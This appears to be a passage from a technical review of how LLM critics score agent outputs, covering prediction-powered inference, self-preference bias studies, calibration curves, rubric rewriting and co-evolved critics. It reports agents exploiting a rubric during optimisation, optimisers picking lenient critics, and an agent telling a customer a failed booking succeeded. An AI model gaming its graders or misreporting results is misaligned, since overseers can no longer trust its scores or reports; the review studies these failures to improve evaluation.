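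If a developer looks at the held-out result and then goes back to optimising, the held-out set becomes part of the selection, and the next winner needs fresh labels. Ten rounds with 50 fresh labels for each round's winner would take 500 labels, plus any used to choose the winners.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to reuse scores. The method repeatedly splits the data, selects a prompt on one part and evaluates it on the other. On a set of mathematics questions, the average error of its estimates was under 0.1 percentage points. The estimate describes how well the selection procedure does over many splits, not how well a particular selected prompt performs. The method also needs scores for every candidate on every item. If those scores came from human labels, the cost would be close to that of the expensive plans in the table.

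### Averages and single outputs

None of these corrections gives a score for a single output. In the worked example, the critic passed 37 labelled outputs, of which 8 were bad. The corrected pass rate of 0.586 does not identify which of the thousands of outputs scored only by the critic are bad. Subtracting the gap of 0.14 from every score would correct the mean but leave the outputs in the same order, so the critic's AUC would still be 0.78.

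Even if a critic passed every output, PPI would give an unbiased average, because the corrected average would equal the average of the human labels. An unbiased corrected average is therefore not evidence that the critic can tell good outputs from bad ones.

The correction can help only with decisions based on average scores. A gate that compares versions of an agent by their averages can use PPI, provided that each version has its own labels. But many systems also use a critic to choose which of several drafts to return, to decide whether the agent should try again, or to select trajectories (full records of an agent's steps on a task) for training. Those decisions depend on the scores of individual outputs, which the correction does not change.

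The same labels can support a crude form of per-output calibration. Of the outputs the critic passed, 29 of 37 (78%) were good, and of those it failed, 1 of 13 (8%) was good. Replacing "pass" with 0.78 and "fail" with 0.08 gives a reasonable probability that each output is good, and Platt scaling does something similar for graded scores by fitting a smooth curve. But the 0.78 and 0.08 would change with the agent's pass rate, and every output the critic passed would still get 0.78, including the eight that the humans rejected. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) uses PPI to correct average scores for search results and proposes calibrated signals for agents' critics as future work.

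## Measurements of critic bias on fixed outputs

Researchers measure a critic's error directly by comparing its verdicts on a fixed set of outputs with an answer key or human labels. Because the critic can't influence the outputs it grades, these studies isolate its errors from the effects of optimisation. Most of them concern self-preference, a critic's tendency to score its own model's outputs higher than their quality warrants.

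### Are the model's own answers simply better?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng brought self-preference to wide attention with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They found that language models could recognise their own news summaries and favoured them, and that models better at recognising their own summaries favoured them more. But summaries have no answer key to check the scores against, so a strong model may score its own higher because they are better.

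One way around this problem is to use tasks with checkable answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 open models as critics on competition mathematics (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Each critic compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models. The informative comparisons are those in which exactly one answer is correct.

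Most of the self-preference in strong models was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model from Alibaba, picked its own mathematics answer in one of these cases, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. More accurate models gave fewer wrong answers, but were generally more likely to pick their own wrong answers over correct ones.

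The 86% figure is based on few cases. It is an unweighted average over the seven opponents, with 100% against five and about 50% against the other two, GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. A later replication had only 20 problems that this model got wrong.

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) substitutes the majority verdict of three models that were not under test. It defines self-preference as the rate at which a critic picks its own answers minus the rate at which the three models pick them. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to a chatbot, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while the three models picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. By this measure, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. A comparison with Llama alone, which picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, might have suggested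 that Qwen favoured itself.

Here the larger models looked less biased, which seems to contradict the results on checkable tasks. Against the same Llama model, the excess was 41.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The two measures differ in how they treat a critic that is merely bad at grading. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the critic's own answer is better, w the chance that it picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and m the chance that it picks its own answer when that answer is better. Then

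excess self-preference = (1 − a)w − a(1 − m).

A critic that chooses at random has w = m = 1/2, so its excess is 1/2 − a. If a tiny model's answers beat a large model's only 8% of the time, the tiny model would have an excess of 42 points by choosing at random, without any preference for its own answers. That is almost exactly the figure for the smallest Qwen model. The measure for checkable tasks uses only w, which depends less directly on a model's overall accuracy, but a critic choosing at random would still have a w of 50%.

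### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Neither design shows whether a critic is more lenient towards its own wrong answers than towards other models' wrong answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* For each question on which the critic's own answer was worse than the alternative, they replaced the critic's answer with another model's answer that was also worse, and asked the critic to choose again. Any difference between how often the critic chose its own worse answer and how often it chose the replacement is the effect of the critic grading itself.

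A rerun of four earlier studies with this control covered 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The table gives some of the results.

| Critic and task | Picks its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
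| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The first row confirms that the smallest Qwen model chose almost at random. The results behind the 10.4% average differ widely, however. In the table's three results from 70-billion-class models, about a third of the measured self-preference remains after the control. At the other end of the range, GPT-4 picked its own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior summaries, on the kind of task that Panickssery and colleagues had used. The labels for that comparison came from GPT-5, so they include any errors it made in judging the summaries.

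The control is imperfect because it matches answers only on being worse than the alternative, and one answer can be much worse than another. Critics that solve the task again should also favour their own wrong answers to some extent, because they may reach the same answer again, while another model's wrong answer may differ. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this second problem by using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the critic's. The results were noisier but consistent with the main ones, so the excess in larger models probably doesn't come only from matching answers, and something in the writing may also contribute.

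The total error matters more to a developer than the part due to authorship. If a critic picks its own wrong answer 54% of the time, all of those errors affect a gate that relies on it. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since disguising who wrote an answer can remove only the errors above the control rate. Reducing the rest requires a critic that is better at the task.

One proposed remedy is to rewrite both answers in the same style. *Beyond the Surface* reports that this cut the excess for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The result fits the idea that critics favour familiar writing, but the rewriting may also have narrowed the gap in quality between the two answers, and that alone would reduce the apparent bias of a critic that often guesses.

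The other remedy is to let the critic reason before giving its verdict. On MATH500, this cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B preferred its own wrong answers from 57% to 19%. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning had inconsistent effects and seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models. Both findings can hold if reasoning makes a critic more accurate overall without reducing its bias toward its own mistakes, in which case the drop in total errors is still useful to developers.

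### Choosing between equally good answers

Another approach is to compare answers of equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then rated each answer from 0 to 10, and two answers to the same prompt counted as equally good if their average ratings differed by at most 0.25.

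Each model compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. It saw each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model picked its own answer both times. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often the model picked a designated answer both times when the pair came from two other models.

| Critic | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
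| LongCat-Flash-Chat (Meituan) | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. Even the two DeepSeek models in the table differ widely in their bias. A developer therefore can't assume that a critic favours its own answers, or infer its bias from its general ability.

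The baseline can't remove a critic's general preference for a certain style or length, although Yang and colleagues intended it to. It counts each pair of other models' answers twice, with a different designated answer each time. A critic that always chose the longer answer would pick the designated one exactly half the time, giving a baseline of 50%. If its own answers were usually longer than the others, it would pick them far more often than that, and the difference would count as self-preference. The experiment therefore shows that LongCat favours answers like its own, but not why.

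"Equally good" is also approximate. The two rating models differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the 0.25 cut-off. Human experts who sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, although the researchers had chosen difficult cases.

Critics showed less self-preference when they chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of those choices decided the verdict. The reduction averaged 31.5% across four models that had favoured themselves, with LongCat's 69.9% reduction accounting for more than half of the gain. Asking critics for reasoning before the verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

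### Accepting corrections to one's own draft

An agent that reviews its own work often has to decide whether to accept a correction, which differs from choosing between two answers. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that self-preference grows over repeated revision. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist valid corrections to text they have written.

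The study used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. Four mid-tier models wrote drafts, and the program identified drafts that broke an instruction and edits that fixed the problem without breaking another. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from another family made the same decision in a fresh conversation. Neither model was told that the program had approved the edit.

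Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the valid edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7), so there was no detectable tendency for models to defend their own drafts. A pilot with 27 drafts found identical rates for the two groups.

The comparison has a serious confound, because the author and the fresh reviewer were different models. Authors' rejection rates were between 14% and 18% for all four families, but reviewers' rates ranged from 9% to 44%. An unusually strict reviewer can therefore hide some of an author's resistance to corrections, or even make the author look lenient. The interval rules out an increase in rejections of more than about 3 points only if the reviewers were as strict as the authors would have been on someone else's draft. Guey and Bougault say more cautiously that they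 can't exclude effects below about 13 points. A cleaner test would show the same model its own draft in a fresh conversation, as well as drafts by others.

GPT-4o-mini classified 38 of the authors' 39 rejections of valid edits as pointing out a flaw in the edit, for example that adding the required name spoiled a limerick's rhyme, and one as expressing a preference for the original. Stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused a decision, but some of these objections may have been sound, because the program checked only the formal instructions.

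The test also gave the models a specific correction to consider, whereas an agent's critic usually has to find the error first. The experiment did not measure whether models overlook more errors in their own drafts than in other models' drafts. The null result is therefore most relevant to systems in which something else, such as a failed unit test, has already located the problem.

### A strict critic of its own robot actions

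The most recent evidence against self-preference comes from an agent with tools in *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled robots in 12 sets of manipulation tasks and stated an intention with each action. A critic received the task, the intention and camera images from before and after the action, and judged whether the action had achieved the intention. Humans labelled 400 of these actions, 136 as successes and 264 as failures.

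When judging its own actions, Astra passed only 19 of the 264 failures. Other frontier models passed between 71 and 81 of the same failures. Taken alone, these figures suggest that self-critique made Astra stricter than an outside critic.

We can also use the paper's accuracy figures to calculate how many successes each critic passed. In the table, every verdict counts as a pass or a fail, and the AUC is calculated from the two pass rates, as in the theory above.

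| Critic | Failures passed (of 264) | Successes passed (of 136) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19 (7%) | 72 (53%) | 0.73 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81 (31%) | 115 (85%) | 0.77 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 71 (27%) | 105 (77%) | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77 (29%) | 103 (76%) | 0.73 |

Astra rejected nearly half of its own successful actions. It was no better than the others at telling successes from failures, and its low number of false passes reflects a general readiness to fail actions in this sample. (The table omits Claude Fable 5.2, because the paper's figures for it conflict. It reportedly passed 75 of the failures, which leaves at most 189 that it could have caught, yet the paper credits it with naming the correct cause of 192.)

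Even Astra's strictness may come from how the sample was built. Du and colleagues took the 400 actions from a dataset that Astra had already labelled, in which they kept one action Astra had passed for every three it had failed. The test set has almost the same ratio, with 91 Astra passes and 309 fails. Most of the failures in the sample were therefore included because Astra had caught them, which lowers its false-pass rate without similarly helping the other critics.

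Over the full set of recorded actions, Astra passed nearly eight for every one it failed. Humans labelled 19 (21%) of its 91 passes in the test set as failures. If the same share applied to all its passes, Astra would have passed about two thirds of the actual failures in the full set, compared with 7% in the test set. This estimate is rough, because it is based on only 91 actions and leaves out those that Astra judged partly successful or impossible to verify. It is probably also too high, because when the human labellers reviewed their disagreements with Astra, they accepted its verdict in most cases. But even if half of the 19 were really successes, Astra would have passed close to half of the failures in the full set.

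The experiment can't show whether Astra favours itself, because Astra controlled the robot in every episode. Even if Astra judges its own actions strictly, it could judge another model's more strictly. Testing this would require Astra's verdicts on comparable failures by a different controller, in a sample chosen without using any critic's verdicts.

Critics in this setting also depend heavily on the agent's stated intention. Without it, Astra's agreement with the human labels fell from 79% to 25%, mostly because Astra classified actions as impossible to verify. The intention helps because it gives the critic a specific result to look for in the images. But it also narrows what the critic checks, and an action can achieve its stated intention and still be wrong for the task.

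### Reluctance to fail wrong outputs

Critics often pass bad outputs, regardless of any bias for or against their own. In the robot test, the three outside critics in the table passed 27% to 31% of the failures, even though they had before-and-after images. The weak critics in the *Hard2Verify* benchmark caught only a small fraction of wrong steps in mathematical proofs.

This error can be almost invisible in an overall accuracy figure if most outputs are good. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its tasks, and a critic passes 96% of the good outputs and 75% of the bad ones. The critic is then correct on 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 89% of outputs, but a critic that passed everything would be correct on 90%. In the robot test, by contrast, most actions were bad. Astra agreed with the human labels on 79% of the actions, and a critic that failed every action would have agreed on 66%.

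A false pass does more damage than a false fail in some uses. If the critic decides whether the agent tries again, a false fail wastes an attempt, while a false pass ends the work with the error still in place. Studies should therefore report the two pass rates separately.

### Agreement with humans and ranking answers to one prompt

Developers often choose a critic because it agrees well with humans overall. Like a high pooled AUC, that agreement may come mostly from easy decisions, and the critic may still rank outputs for the same task poorly.

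LLM critics can match human preferences on average but still disagree with humans on many individual comparisons. *Beyond the Surface* validated its three-model majority against human choices between answers by Llama 3.1 70B and 8B to 100 prompts. Humans preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time, and the three-model majority preferred it 66% of the time. They chose the same answer for only 74 of the 100 prompts, compared with about 54 expected from independent choices at those rates. Most of the disagreements cancelled out in the averages, but any one of them could still leave a user with the worse draft.

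On checkable tasks, a critic's accuracy in comparing its own answers with another model's depends heavily on which model that is. The figures below give Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on pairs in which exactly one of the two answers was correct. A verdict of a tie counts as an error.

| Task | Against Llama 3.2 1B | Against GPT-4o | Average over seven opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 98.0% | 76.4% | 92.4% |
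| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 90.8% | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 93.9% | 42.1% | 76.7% |

Against a weak opponent, a critic can be right nearly every time by always choosing its own answer. Qwen came close to doing this against Mistral-7B on mathematics. It judged 98.8% of the pairs correctly, but chose its own answer every time that answer was wrong. An optimiser usually compares two versions of one agent, which are about equally capable, so the GPT-4o column is probably the better guide to how such a critic would perform there.

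Yang and colleagues tested ranking more directly, with pairs of answers to the same prompt whose ratings differed by at least 2.5 points out of 10. The best of the 20 critics still chose the lower-rated answer 13% of the time. Four critics, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, performed close to chance. The instruction to reply with a single letter may partly explain the reasoning models' results, since they normally reason at length before they answer. Smaller differences, such as those between successive versions of a prompt, should be harder to detect.

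Another problem is that pass/fail scoring often gives two outputs the same score. If a critic with GPT-6.1 Sol's pass rates in the robot test independently judged one good and one bad output for the same task, it would rank them correctly 59% of the time, rank them wrongly 5% of the time, and give both the same verdict 37% of the time. These ties don't help select the better output, even though the critic's individual verdicts are right fairly often.

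Asking the critic to compare two outputs directly can break ties, but it introduces position effects, in which the choice depends on the order of the outputs. In an extreme case from Yang and colleagues' data, Llama 3.2 3B chose the same answer in both orders for only about 1% of pairs. It was choosing almost entirely by position, which is the only reason its measured self-preference was near zero. Running each comparison in both orders exposes this problem but doubles the number of comparisons.

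Critics also tend to favour longer answers, which is why *Beyond the Surface* capped the length of responses. An agent's optimiser has no such cap unless the developer adds one. Before relying on a critic, developers can check it by having humans compare pairs of outputs for the same tasks, taken from versions of the agent that are close in quality, and counting how often the critic picks the same winner as the humans in both presentation orders.

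## Tests of fitting critics to a small set of human labels

A developer with a small labelled set can use it to correct the critic's scores or to rewrite the critic's instructions. Researchers have tested both, though in several tests the labels came from a program or a stronger model instead of humans.

### Correcting a search metric

In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) applied PPI to product search in an Amazon shopping application in India, where many customers type Hindi words in Latin script. They tested whether rewriting the queries in plain English improved Precision@K, the share of the first K results that are relevant.

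Humans and critics label one result at a time, but Precision@K is calculated for a whole query, so PPI needs one critic score per query. The critic gives each result a probability of being relevant, and its score for the query is the expected Precision@K over every possible combination of relevant and irrelevant products. A catalogue of |C| products has 2^|C| combinations, too many to sum when |C| is in the millions. Divekar and Majumder point out that only the K retrieved products affect the metric, which leaves 2^K combinations, or 16 for K = 4. They calculate each combination's probability by multiplying those of the individual results, which assumes that the results are independent.

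For Precision@K even the 16 combinations are unnecessary. The metric is an average, and the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so the sum always equals

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K)/K,

whether or not the results are independent. If the critic gives four results probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, its score for the query is 0.65. The enumeration and the independence assumption matter only for metrics that are not averages, such as whether all K results are relevant.

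Divekar and Majumder first tested the method on ESCI, a public set of shopping queries with human labels. With 30 labelled queries and Claude 3 Sonnet's scores for 60,000 others, the standard error fell from 4.45 to 3.50 percentage points, about what 48 labelled queries would give alone. With scores from the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, it fell to 3.86, equivalent to about 40 labelled queries. Scoring the 60,000 queries cost $946 with Sonnet and $79 with Haiku, but Divekar and Majumder conclude that the gains level off at about 100 unlabelled queries per labelled one. The variance formula for PPI suggests that about ten per labelled query give most of the gain.

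The benchmark figures are not entirely consistent. Elsewhere the paper reports a standard error for Sonnet of 4.45 with 60,000 unlabelled queries, which is no improvement, but 3.45 with only 300. For a given weight on the critic, more unlabelled queries can't increase the variance. The discrepancy may come from different weights or from chance, since each standard error was estimated from 50 repeated samples and is therefore uncertain by about 10%.

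In the production test, domain experts spent two hours labelling results for 100 queries, and the critic scored another 8,400. The table gives the estimates under a strict definition of relevance. (Divekar and Majumder disguised the levels with a random baseline.)

| Estimate | No rewriting | Simple rewriting | Rewriting that keeps Indian terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone, top four results | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
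| Critic alone, top four results | 74.9% | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| PRECISE, top four results | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| PRECISE, top result only | 55.1% | 59.5% | 59.7% |

An A/B test confirmed the ranking in the table's third row. Simple rewriting raised daily sales by 4.07%, compared with 1.74% for the version that kept Indian terms.

This is weaker support for PRECISE than it looks. The paper gives estimates for two definitions of relevance and three values of K. Simple rewriting ranked first in only three of these six cases with PRECISE, but in all six with the 100 human labels alone. The critic alone also scored both kinds of rewriting above no rewriting, although Divekar later wrote that it could not distinguish the variants. The correction removed a large upward bias from the critic's scores, but the test doesn't show that it improved the decision. 100 labelled queries are too few to settle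 differences of a point or less, because the standard error of a pass/fail average over 100 queries can be as high as 5 points.

### From search results to agent steps

Divekar's June 2026 proposal to extend the method to agents' critics is brief. Judging by the search version, a task would replace the query, and the steps of a trajectory would replace the search results. Humans would label the steps of a few trajectories, and the critic would then estimate the probability that each step is correct in many more trajectories.

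If the score of a trajectory is its share of correct steps, the critic's probabilities can be averaged as before. But developers usually care about whether a trajectory succeeds, and one with nine good steps and one fatal mistake has failed. If success requires every step to be correct, the critic's score should be the probability that all of them are. If errors are independent, ten steps that each have a 0.9 probability of being correct give a score of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. With the same step probabilities, the score is 0.9 if the errors always occur together, 0 if no two ever occur in the same trajectory, and can take any value in between for other patterns of errors.

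Independence between steps is hard to defend for agents. An agent that misreads the task at step two will probably act on the misreading in later steps. The critic's errors are also linked, because a critic that accepts a false claim early in the trajectory will tend to pass later steps that rely on it. Agents can also recover from mistakes, so the rule that every step must be correct for the agent to succeed is often wrong.

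With PPI, a false independence assumption would only reduce the number of labels saved, as long as humans also label whether each sampled trajectory succeeded. The assumption would do more harm if an optimiser used the scores to choose between individual trajectories. If every step scores 0.9, a 20-step trajectory scores 0.12 and a 10-step trajectory scores 0.35, so the optimiser would favour short trajectories whether or not they were better.

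One solution is to ask the critic for the probability that each step is correct given that all the earlier ones were. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the joint probability without assuming independence. It also avoids enumerating every combination of step labels, of which a 50-step trajectory has about 10¹⁵. Asking the critic for a single probability that the whole trajectory succeeded is simpler still, but it gives up the step labels.

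Correlated step labels also give less information than the same number of independent labels. Suppose humans label 50 trajectories of 20 steps each, and labels within a trajectory have a pairwise correlation of 0.3. For estimating the average quality of a step, the 1,000 labels are equivalent to only 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 149, independent ones. Labelling a few steps in many trajectories is therefore usually better than labelling every step in a few, unless the metric depends on the whole trajectory.

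### Fitting a curve to the critic's scores

A developer can also use the labels to convert each critic score into a predicted label. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) does this with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the critic's score rises. Suppose outputs with critic scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 have average labels of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, with equally many outputs at each score. The average label falls between the last two scores, so the method replaces both values with their mean, giving 0.4, 0.55 and 0.55. A second version also accounts for response length, because critics often favour long answers.

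To estimate an average, they essentially apply PPI with the fitted curve as the critic, using cross-fitting to measure the curve's remaining error.

The main test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five configurations: a Llama model, the same model with a different random seed, a larger Llama model, a version with a changed prompt, and one that was deliberately unhelpful. The critic was GPT-4.1-nano, and the labels came from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much. The test therefore measures how well a cheap model can predict an expensive model's labels. Human labels might be harder to predict.

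On average across many sample sizes and labelled shares, the raw critic ranked 90.9% of configuration pairs correctly. The curve raised this to 91.8%, and including length raised it to 94.4%. With about 5,000 prompts and 250 labels, accuracy was 99%, and scoring all five configurations cost $4.05, compared with $55 for GPT-5 alone. However, four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful configuration, so the comparisons were easier than those between successive versions of an agent.

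The curve helped much more with the size of the scores than with the ranking. It cut the typical error of a configuration's average score from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% intervals from raw scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions, while intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the curve contained it about 95% of the time.

Unlike PPI, the curve also gives every output a calibrated score. It can reverse the critic's ranking of outputs only if it includes length, which is probably why including length improved the ranking of configurations.

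Landesberg and Narayan reuse one curve across configurations, but first test it with 50 to 200 labels from each new configuration. If the mean error differs clearly from zero, they fit a new curve or decline to report a score. The curve passed for three of the four new configurations but overrated the unhelpful one by 0.31. They also found that it failed when GPT-4o-mini scored its own programs, overrating them by 0.065.

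An error of 0.31 is easy to detect. If errors on single outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, a test with 50 labels has an 80% chance of detecting a mean shift of about 0.08, and 200 labels would give the same chance of detecting a shift of about 0.04. A new version of an agent can therefore pass the test even when its lead of a few points comes from the critic's error.

A separate experiment compared the curve with the Rogan–Gladen correction on 9,999 Chatbot Arena comparisons. The curve's typical error was 0.004, against 0.061 for Rogan–Gladen, which needs pass/fail verdicts and so discards the critic's degree of confidence. When Landesberg and Narayan made the labelled set unrepresentative, with 30% or 70% wins against about 51% in the test set, the curve was off by 0.14 and Rogan–Gladen remained nearly unbiased. A labelled set that a developer has filled with failures therefore needs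 reweighting before a curve is fitted to it.

### Rewriting the critic's rubric

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, use labelled trajectories to rewrite a critic's rubric with a method called RubricForge. The aim is to give the critic new evidence to look for, which neither PPI nor a curve does, and to reduce false passes on trajectories that read well but failed. In one example, a booking tool returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. A critic with a general-purpose rubric passed the trajectory.

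The critic grades four training trajectories at a time. A model then reads the ones the critic got wrong, along with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe the evidence the critic missed. After about 200 gradings, the method keeps the rubric whose grades agree best with the labels in a separate validation set. The main test used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in which a program checks the final state of a database. This check supplied all the labels, for 85 trajectories used in rewriting, 26 in selection and 62 in the final test. One small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, served as both agent and critic.

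| Result on the 62 test trajectories | Original rubric | Rewritten rubric | Original rubric plus four labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes passed (of 10) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Failures passed (of 52) | 9 | 6 | 17 |
| Agreement with the program | 72.6% | 77.4% | 61.3% |

Quinn and colleagues say the rewritten rubric passed failures about half as often, but the number fell from nine to six, which is a drop of one third and could easily be chance (p = 0.25). Confirming an improvement of this size with 80% probability would take about 140 failed trajectories, even if the two rubrics again disagreed only in one direction. The critic still rejected eight of the ten successes, and its graded scores were no better than guessing (AUC 0.485). A model this small may be too weak to judge these tasks with any rubric.

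The selection step also shows signs of the winner's curse. The best of six rubrics raised agreement on the validation set by 12 percentage points, from 17 to 20 of the 26 trajectories, but raised agreement on the test set by only 5 points. Removing criteria one at a time from the rewritten rubric changed the number of false passes by at most one, which is too little to establish which criteria help.

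On WebShop, a shopping benchmark with graded outcomes, the rewritten rubric passed 22 of 47 failures, compared with 23 for the original. Its scores ranked the outcomes slightly better, with the rank correlation rising from 0.37 to 0.41, but their average error also rose, from 0.29 to 0.34. A rewritten critic may therefore still need a fitted curve to bring its scores in line with actual outcomes.

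### Building a metric from ten reference items

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses far fewer labels. Its metric combines small detectors, each for one kind of defect, and a search adds, changes and removes detectors until the metric agrees with ten reference items.

Ten labelled items are far too few to identify a good metric on their own. A detector that flips a coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten pass/fail labels, so a search through 1,000 such independent detectors has a 62% chance of finding at least one perfect match. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reward agreement with a consensus on unlabelled outputs, and they audit the metric on a reference set hidden from the search. When they removed the safeguards based on reference items, the metric became a detector that carried no information.

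They used the metric to improve an agent's skills in programming, database queries and report writing. The agent improved 88% to 110% as much as it did when the same optimiser used ground truth or the best available rubric. Figures above 100% presumably reflect variation between runs. These results suggest that a metric with very few reference items can guide an optimiser well, at least where simple detectors can find most of the defects.

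However, the safeguards did not prevent gaming. On report writing, optimisation produced skills that exploited the rubric, and an independent judge was needed to detect this. One detector fixed the problem. Another judge then preferred the new reports to the pre-optimisation ones in 77% of decided pairs. A developer who uses this approach therefore needs an outside check on the outputs as well as the ten items.

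### Evolving the critic alongside the agent

A fixed critic may become less useful as the agent improves, but changing the critic during optimisation is also risky. *DecoEvo* (2026) warns that an optimiser that selects critics by the agent's score can raise that score by choosing a more lenient critic. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by selecting critics on labelled data that the agent can't influence.

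The system searches over programs that contain both agents and critics, and it divides the search into periods. In each period, one fixed critic scores all the agents while new critics compete on a held-out set of human decisions or other ground truth. A new critic replaces the current one only if it scores higher on that set. After a replacement, the system erases every result that depended on the old critic, because scores from different critics are not comparable.

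The comparison between critics allows for luck in small samples. A critic that gets S cases right and F wrong scores the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which is a cautious estimate of its accuracy. Nine correct out of ten gives 0.64, while 90 out of 100 gives 0.84. This makes it harder for a critic tested on only a few cases to win, but repeated selection on the same labelled set can still favour critics that happen to fit it, so Iacob and colleagues keep a further test set out of the search.

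The evolved critic was more accurate than the alternatives on Olympiad proofs graded by humans, and the search that found it cost a third as much as a search with fixed critics. The benefit to the proof-writing agent is less clear. The agent averaged 4.33 out of 7 from a panel of three critics, compared with 4.07 for an existing hand-designed system, but the standard errors were about 0.4 and the panel included the evolved critic. Without that critic, the agent averaged 4.03 and the existing system 4.08.

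The evidence is better in programming, where tests measured the result. The search used both the tests and an evolved code reviewer. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of unseen tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a search without the reviewer.

Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct a bias towards AI-written text in critics that review scientific papers. A reviewer from the fixed-critic search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The researchers rewarded new reviewers for rejecting the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 32% of human-written papers and 29% to 31% of AI-written ones.

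Similar acceptance rates don't show that the bias is gone, because no human had judged the AI-written papers. If they were worse than the human-written ones, an unbiased reviewer should have accepted fewer of them. The new reviewer was also very strict. Humans had accepted half of the papers in the labelled set, and the reviewer agreed with them on 80%. That agreement and its acceptance rate imply that it accepted about 62% of the papers humans had accepted and 2% of those they had rejected. When these reviewers guided the search, a panel of four critics accepted 40.5% of the agent's papers, up from 21.8% with a fixed critic. The panel included the new reviewer, and no human read those papers either.

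### Tuning one critic for several criteria

Critics often have to score several qualities at once, such as the accuracy and clarity of an agent's answer. Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, found that rewriting a single prompt to serve several criteria can fail. They tuned the prompt on 160 news summaries and tested it on 480, all scored by human experts for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. One model compared the critic's scores with the human ones, another turned the differences into suggested edits, and a third rewrote the prompt.

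In six of ten set-ups with Qwen3 models, no edited prompt beat the starting instruction, "Rate from 1 to 5". Tuning a separate prompt for each criterion worked best, but raised the average rank correlation with human scores only from 0.274 to 0.305. Without a validation check, the correlation for one set-up covering all four criteria fell from 0.283 to 0.184 in seven rounds, so the edits improved agreement on the training examples but reduced it on new ones. Rejecting edits that raised the validation error prevented most of this decline but produced little improvement.

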